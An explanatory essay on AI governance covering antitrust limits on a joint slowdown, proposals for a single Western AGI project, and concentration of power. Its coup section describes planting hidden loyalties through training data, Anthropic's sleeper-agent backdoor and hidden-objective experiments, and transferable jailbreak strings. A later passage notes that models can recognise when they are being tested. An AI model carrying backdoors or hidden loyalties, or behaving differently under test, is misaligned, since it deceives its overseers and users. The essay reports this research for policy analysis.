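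Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to AI. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have agreed on safety tests instead and let the time needed for testing delay releases. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He would defend the agreements as ancillary restraints, limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work.

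Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines paid the European Commission fines of about $1 billion for also agreeing not to do better than the legal emissions limits. AI developers that set a joint limit on capability would similarly be agreeing to hold back an improvement.

American companies have several possible ways to get protection:

- **Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will use the rule of reason for joint research, and limits the damages if the companies notify the government. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection. The Act suits a shared safety laboratory much better than a promise by each company to hold back its own models.
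- **A business review letter.** Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned agreement. A favourable answer does not stop customers from suing.
- **The Defense Production Act.** The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors for national defence, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims. It requires the administration's active support.
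- **Lobbying.** Companies may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. This covers most of the July letter.

Amodei asked for something broader, a waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman said OpenAI could start on common safety work without waiting for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest rules for the companies to hold safety talks without one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning.

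The administration seems unlikely to help. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors, according to AI Central.

Four chatbot subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). They accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to the companies arranging this in a private deal. Their complaint relies on public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The case looks weak, because the companies named no limit and kept releasing models. Even so, any lawyer at these companies will now be nervous about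 private conversations on release dates.

A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of this problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of its competitors. Amodei moved in that direction in his second essay. Congress may be more sympathetic once Democrats take control in January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill.

### What a well-funded outsider could do

In the racing model, an outsider could also undermine an agreement. Suppose the members agree to be perfectly safe, and the best of them has a skill of 0.9. An outsider with a skill of 0.6 can then win with any safety level below 0.7. If e is 0.5, winning is worth almost 0.7 to the outsider and losing is worth only 0.5, so it races. The members could prevent this by lowering their own safety to 0.6, which is their lead over the outsider, 0.3, divided by e. An agreement removes the rivalry among its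 members, but their lead over the best outsider still limits how safe they can be without giving it a reason to race.

Some absences therefore matter much more than others. Of the eight developers within ten points of the record on Epoch's index in August, the five American ones signed the White House accord and the three Chinese ones did not. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new American model were delayed by 60 to 90 days and the Chinese companies did not slow down at all, the delays would use up that lead in two to six generations. Losing the lead would probably take longer in practice, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from.

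Thinking Machines was further behind, so it could stay out of an agreement without putting much pressure on the members. SSI's position is harder to judge, since nobody outside the company knows how capable its models are. It has around $8 billion, no customers to lose and a founder who signed the July letter, so it could join an agreement without giving up much. Or it could stay out and use the delay to catch up. Its investors might prefer that, since a start-up is worth more if its biggest competitors have promised to wait. It could also hire researchers from the leading companies who do not want to wait.

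Any developer outside the agreement still needs chips, and SSI plans to get its next ones from Nvidia. A supplier could refuse to sell to a developer that rejects the common rules. But if the leading developers and their suppliers agreed on such a refusal, it would be a group boycott, which is riskier under antitrust law than the slowdown itself. A government could lawfully require anyone buying large numbers of chips to follow the rules. That requirement would apply to SSI and every other laboratory that depends on American suppliers, but it would not stop a Chinese developer using domestic or smuggled chips.

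## The proposal for a single Western AGI project

AI developers need an agreement to slow down together only because they are separate companies. A more radical idea is to merge the frontier development of the United States and its allies into one project, owned by governments alone or jointly with companies. The project would try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

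### The Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, referring to the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted the government to sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their orders the highest defence priority with suppliers. The plan was less drastic than its name, because several companies could have taken the money and kept competing instead of merging into a single project.

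The comparison with the bomb has many critics. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started and oversaw the Manhattan Project and understood the science. The historian Adam Tooze notes that the main figures in AI are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In practice, a government would have to take over existing companies and depend on their staff to explain the technology it had acquired.

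Other proposals take CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. European states have shared its costs since 1954 because few could afford such large machines alone. Most people who want a "CERN for AI" mean a public laboratory with enough chips to do research that only companies can now afford, which would add a developer to the field. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in their 2023 paper *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing that an international body be the only developer of advanced AI, with a worldwide ban on everybody else.

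In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, examines whether governments should build AGI together. One design it considers is modelled on Intelsat, the American-led consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. Members voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States could lead while its partners had a real share. An AI version would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. Forethought has no current plans to continue this research.

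### What governments have done since 2024

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is a programme for using AI in science, although the White House invoked the Manhattan Project at its launch. It links the Energy Department and its 17 national laboratories with companies and universities. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* relays a report that the programme's budget is $1 billion, half of it from Japan. Anthropic spent ten times that budget on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

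In June 2026 Trump said that a partnership between the public and the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, describes the idea as partial government ownership. Three days later, the R Street Institute replied in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take the companies over completely because he thinks oligarchs cannot be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction. Public ownership and merger are separate questions, though, because a government could own a tenth or all of each of five developers and still let them compete.

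So far the administration has preferred to deal with the companies one by one. On 3 December 2026 officials met the six companies behind the White House accord and set dates for some of its promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of December. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027.

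Europe has moved closer to the CERN idea. In February 2025, the European Commission compared its planned AI "gigafactories", very large public-private computing centres, to a CERN for AI. It opened a call for seven of them in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). On 2 December, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes as a public-private venture.

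Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory owned by a consortium of states. Private partners, including the chip company AMD, have promised €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven countries are considering adding 100 million chip-hours a year from public computers.

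Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a joint laboratory for frontier models, due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Its computing budget of a hundred million chip-hours a year is too small to support that description. It would keep about 11,400 chips busy, roughly 1 per cent of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025 if each chip matched an H100. At the speed assumed earlier, Grok 4's final training run would use up three and a half years of EFAI's budget. EFAI's founders seem to know this, since they plan to work on simulation, new training methods and models of the physical world instead of chatbots.

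A joint Western project would also need allies who trust each other. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen complained in December that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). She wants Europe to invest where depending on others is riskiest. An American project that controlled the only strong Western models would increase that dependence unless Europeans had a real share in it.

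### The case for one project

Security against theft is a good reason to merge. A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the result of billions of dollars of research. In compressed form, even a model as large as DeepSeek's V4-Pro would fit on a portable hard drive. In 2024 researchers at the think tank RAND identified about 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and thought developers would probably need government help to resist theft by the most capable states.

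Insiders are also a danger. In late 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, accusing him of hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room used by executives. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* quotes Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, as calling commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities". He did not say that a state was behind the OpenAI case, and nobody has proved the charge in court.

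Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how merging the projects would affect security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to spend on defending them and easier access to the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign states would attack it harder and perhaps earlier. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, and one very large project could have more of both than several small ones. A spy inside it could also learn everything at once. The government could instead protect five companies separately, or refuse to let them operate until they met strict security standards.

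A merger would end the commercial race among American developers, which gives them a reason to cut corners. Forethought thinks the benefit could be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can also compete, and competition sometimes improves safety, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and want to look responsible. Events in 2026 support both views. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators on the day Anthropic made it, but competition had already led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause.

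Oversight would also be easier, since overseers would know where all the strongest models were. But they could no longer compare one developer with another, and there would be no rival engineers to point out what the project had missed. If the government ran the project, it would also be responsible for overseeing its own work.

Finally, a merger would reduce the number of chances for something to go wrong. Suppose every developer that builds AGI has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of it. With one developer the risk is 5 per cent. With five independent developers it is

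1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent

The real difference would be smaller, because the developers use similar methods and a flaw in one system would often appear in the others. The calculation also assumes that the merged project is as careful as each of the five, which depends on who runs it and why they set it up.

### What China would do

Forethought argues that a faster American project could be safer, because a bigger lead over China would leave more time to stop for safety work, as in the racing model.

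Pooling chips would help the United States pull ahead. At the end of 2025, the five large American developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use, three and a half times as many as OpenAI alone. But OpenAI was quadrupling its compute every year, so it would have reached that total by itself in about 11 months. A merger would also take time, since the five companies use different chips and software. A government project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer teams would be trying different ideas.

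China would react as well. It could merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or try harder to steal the American models. Forethought also mentions more drastic steps, such as a blockade of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips come from. American politics could also make caution harder. If Congress had set up the project to beat China, the project's director would struggle to justify a pause even with a comfortable lead.

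Forethought is unsure how centralising would affect the race, but its best guess is that the race would intensify because China would speed up. This seems plausible for any project called a Manhattan Project. An Intelsat-style consortium that sold its services widely might alarm China less, but it would probably be slower to set up.

### How a few people could use AI to take power

Forethought objects to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could then help a small group seize control of a country. No one is known to have tried any of them, so the argument rests on reasoning about future systems and on experiments with present ones.

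#### Replacing people who might refuse

A leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs thousands of people to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and lawmakers voted to end martial law within three hours. AI could weaken this protection gradually:

1. The army, police and civil service give AI systems work that people used to do, because the systems are faster and cheaper.
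2. The systems take instructions from the top of the organisation, and nobody has trained them to refuse illegal ones.
3. The leader needs fewer people and can dismiss those who object.
4. When the leader gives an illegal order, the people who would have refused it no longer have jobs that matter.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup. This training works only if the leader cannot secretly order engineers to retrain the systems.

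#### Building in a hidden loyalty

An AI system could appear to serve everyone while secretly working for one person. An insider could add training examples that teach the model to favour that person in certain situations and behave normally in tests. If developers then used the model to help train its successor, the successor might acquire the same loyalty. The army or the government could later buy the successor without knowing this.

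Experiments at Anthropic show that part of this is possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. In 2025 Anthropic gave another model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Outside customers usually have only the fourth team's level of access. Nobody has shown that a model can plan a coup for a secret master, which would require much more than inserting bad code.

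#### Keeping the strongest AI for a few

Suppose a developer builds a system that can do the work of its best researchers, and runs a million copies. The head of the company decides who may use them. A small group could then direct more skilled work than any rival government department could, and use it to break into computer networks, plan political strategy or design weapons. Opponents would have only weaker systems to detect or resist what the group was doing. If the system also improved itself quickly, the group's advantage could grow before anyone outside knew.

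### Which dangers come from having only one project

| Danger | One project | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | Possible | Possible if any one of them supplies the workers |
| Hidden loyalties | Harder for outsiders to discover | More insiders could try, but rivals could look for them |
| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Built into the design | Possible if one developer gets far ahead or keeps its best models private |

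Having several developers does little to stop a leader from replacing soldiers and officials with AI. A government needs only one willing supplier, so if four developers insist on systems that refuse illegal orders, a fifth can win the contract by dropping that requirement. A single project could be safer in this respect if it had strict rules that the leader did not write.

Five companies would employ more people who could plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system than a single project would. But each company's competitors would also have experts who know how to find a hidden loyalty and would benefit commercially from exposing it. A customer worried about hidden loyalties could use one company's system to check another's, unless both came from the same base model.

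Exclusive access is much easier with one project. Competing companies each have a strong reason to sell their best model, because customers would otherwise buy from a rival. Forethought argues that a merged project would lack this incentive, so the rest of the world would get weaker AI later and at a higher price. But having five developers doesn't guarantee broad access, since a company can hold back its best model, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview, and leads could last much longer if AI takes over the research.

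The case against a merger therefore depends mainly on exclusive access and on the loss of outside experts who could notice a plot. It is narrower than a general fear of AI-enabled coups, which can happen with or without a merger.

### Who controls the developers now

Ackerman and other supporters of nationalisation can fairly reply that a few people already control these companies.

| Developer | Who has formal control | How |
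|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | It appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Anthropic | Its founders | A special Class F share |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61 per cent of the votes in 2025 |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 82 per cent of the votes expected after its listing |

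As an unusual safeguard, Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the right to choose a growing number of directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the October 2026 prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, when the trust takes charge. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. If he is right, the trust is only a weak check on the founders for now.

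OpenAI's founding non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, when the company changed its structure. The foundation held about 26 per cent of the company's shares, but special rights let it appoint the whole board. Its safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Formally, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's, because the foundation does not have to wait for a director to leave. But the foundation and the company began with almost the same directors, so most of the people overseeing the company were also running it.

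Formal rights can matter less than they seem to. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and OpenAI could not train models without them. Once AI systems do most of the research, a threat to resign will matter less, just as a soldier's refusal to follow orders will matter less once AI can replace soldiers. Employees could then lose their influence at every developer, whether or not it has merged with others.

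The best argument for nationalisation is that it would take control from five small groups, including those led by Musk and Zuckerberg, and give it to a government that voters can remove. But the government already controls the army, the police and the courts' budgets. A president who wants to misuse AI might only have to appoint the public project's director. With five private developers, the president has to persuade or force a company to help, and the company may refuse publicly or go to court.

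### Ways to limit a single project

Forethought suggests several ways to make a merger less dangerous. The project could do only the first phase of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. These rules would keep strong AI available to other people, but Forethought doubts that they would last. A company that faces competitors has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly sells them only while somebody enforces the rule. Forethought has seen no plan that explains what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its limits.

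It also suggests how to stop one of several private developers from becoming a monopoly. The government could make the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra chips. If the largest runs use 4.6 times as much compute each year and methods become 2.8 times as efficient, effective compute rises about 13-fold a year, so a tenth of it corresponds to a delay of about 11 months. Competitors with enough chips to run the models would then never be much more than 11 months behind. The drawback is that each sale creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

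Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain. It thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Its researchers put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, but say a much higher estimate could change their minds, because they might then accept a large concentration of power to avoid disaster.

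Forethought's conclusion still seems right, but events since 2024 have weakened its assumption that governments could fairly easily regulate the harmful effects of racing among Western companies. American law still doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, and the White House accord is unenforceable. If governments cannot regulate five companies, keeping them separate is worse than Forethought expected. But a government that lacks the will or skill to regulate companies is also unlikely to run a monopoly safely.

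### When separate developers fail together

Having five developers gives less protection if they all fail in the same way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day because they had all bought the same product. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that dependence on a few AI models could cause similar failures in finance or health care. The 2026 edition reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week.

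Using several models helps only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three models each give a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and a hospital accepts whatever at least two of them say is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent

If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 10 per cent and the extra models are useless. Real models are somewhere in between. In a 2025 paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

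An attack developed on one model can also work on others. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial chatbots. The strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but succeeded only about 2 per cent of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. With only one project and one base model, there might have been no alternative that resisted the attack.

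The developers also rely on the same outside companies. Nvidia supplies most of them with chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced chips, and a few companies own the data centres. Testing is concentrated as well. In 2026 Meta and Google both had incidents involving the same contractor during tests of their models. Whoever was at fault, such cases show how one company's mistake can affect two competing developers.

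Regulators could therefore count testers and suppliers as well as developers. Illinois's audit rule does not help if one firm audits every developer with the same method. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says that some models can now tell when they are being tested. This is another reason to use a variety of testers, because a model that has learned to recognise one tester's methods might still be caught by another's.

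### The case for spreading capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the thinking behind a single project. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should not try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They say that rules restricting who can have it would be hard to enforce as training became cheaper, and that society would be unprepared when those rules failed. Concentration would also leave many products with the same weakness, they argue, much as shared flaws in Windows once let computer worms spread around the world.

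They want resilience instead, which is society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, email providers can block AI-written scams without controlling who has the AI, and software companies can use strong models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. These defences work whether the attacker used a model from OpenAI, a stolen copy or an open-weight model. They also give the public some protection from the owners of the strongest models.

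*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical way to spread capability. "Judge" models would rate thousands of existing models on qualities such as accuracy and legality, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable one. A small company with an excellent medical model could then find users without building a general chatbot. The proposal would help less against concentrated power than it sounds, because many hard tasks would still go to the few frontier models and a popular router would become a new single point of failure. The lead author works for Martian, which sells routing.

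Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for everyday harms than for catastrophes. They expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave time to strengthen defences. But open-weight models now catch up with leading models on cyber tests within months, and many hospitals take longer to replace old software. A patch can at least repair a computer, but if a model helped somebody design a dangerous virus, defending people against it would require vaccines, ventilation and disease monitoring, which take years to build.

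Governments can strengthen defences without deciding whether to slow AI down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend resilience measures, transparency and tools for verifying international agreements. They are unsure whether slowing development would do more good than harm, so they favour measures that would have few downsides if the worst risks never appear. They also want to avoid any new regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies. A single AGI project would not meet these criteria, and governments would find it hard to undo if it proved a mistake.
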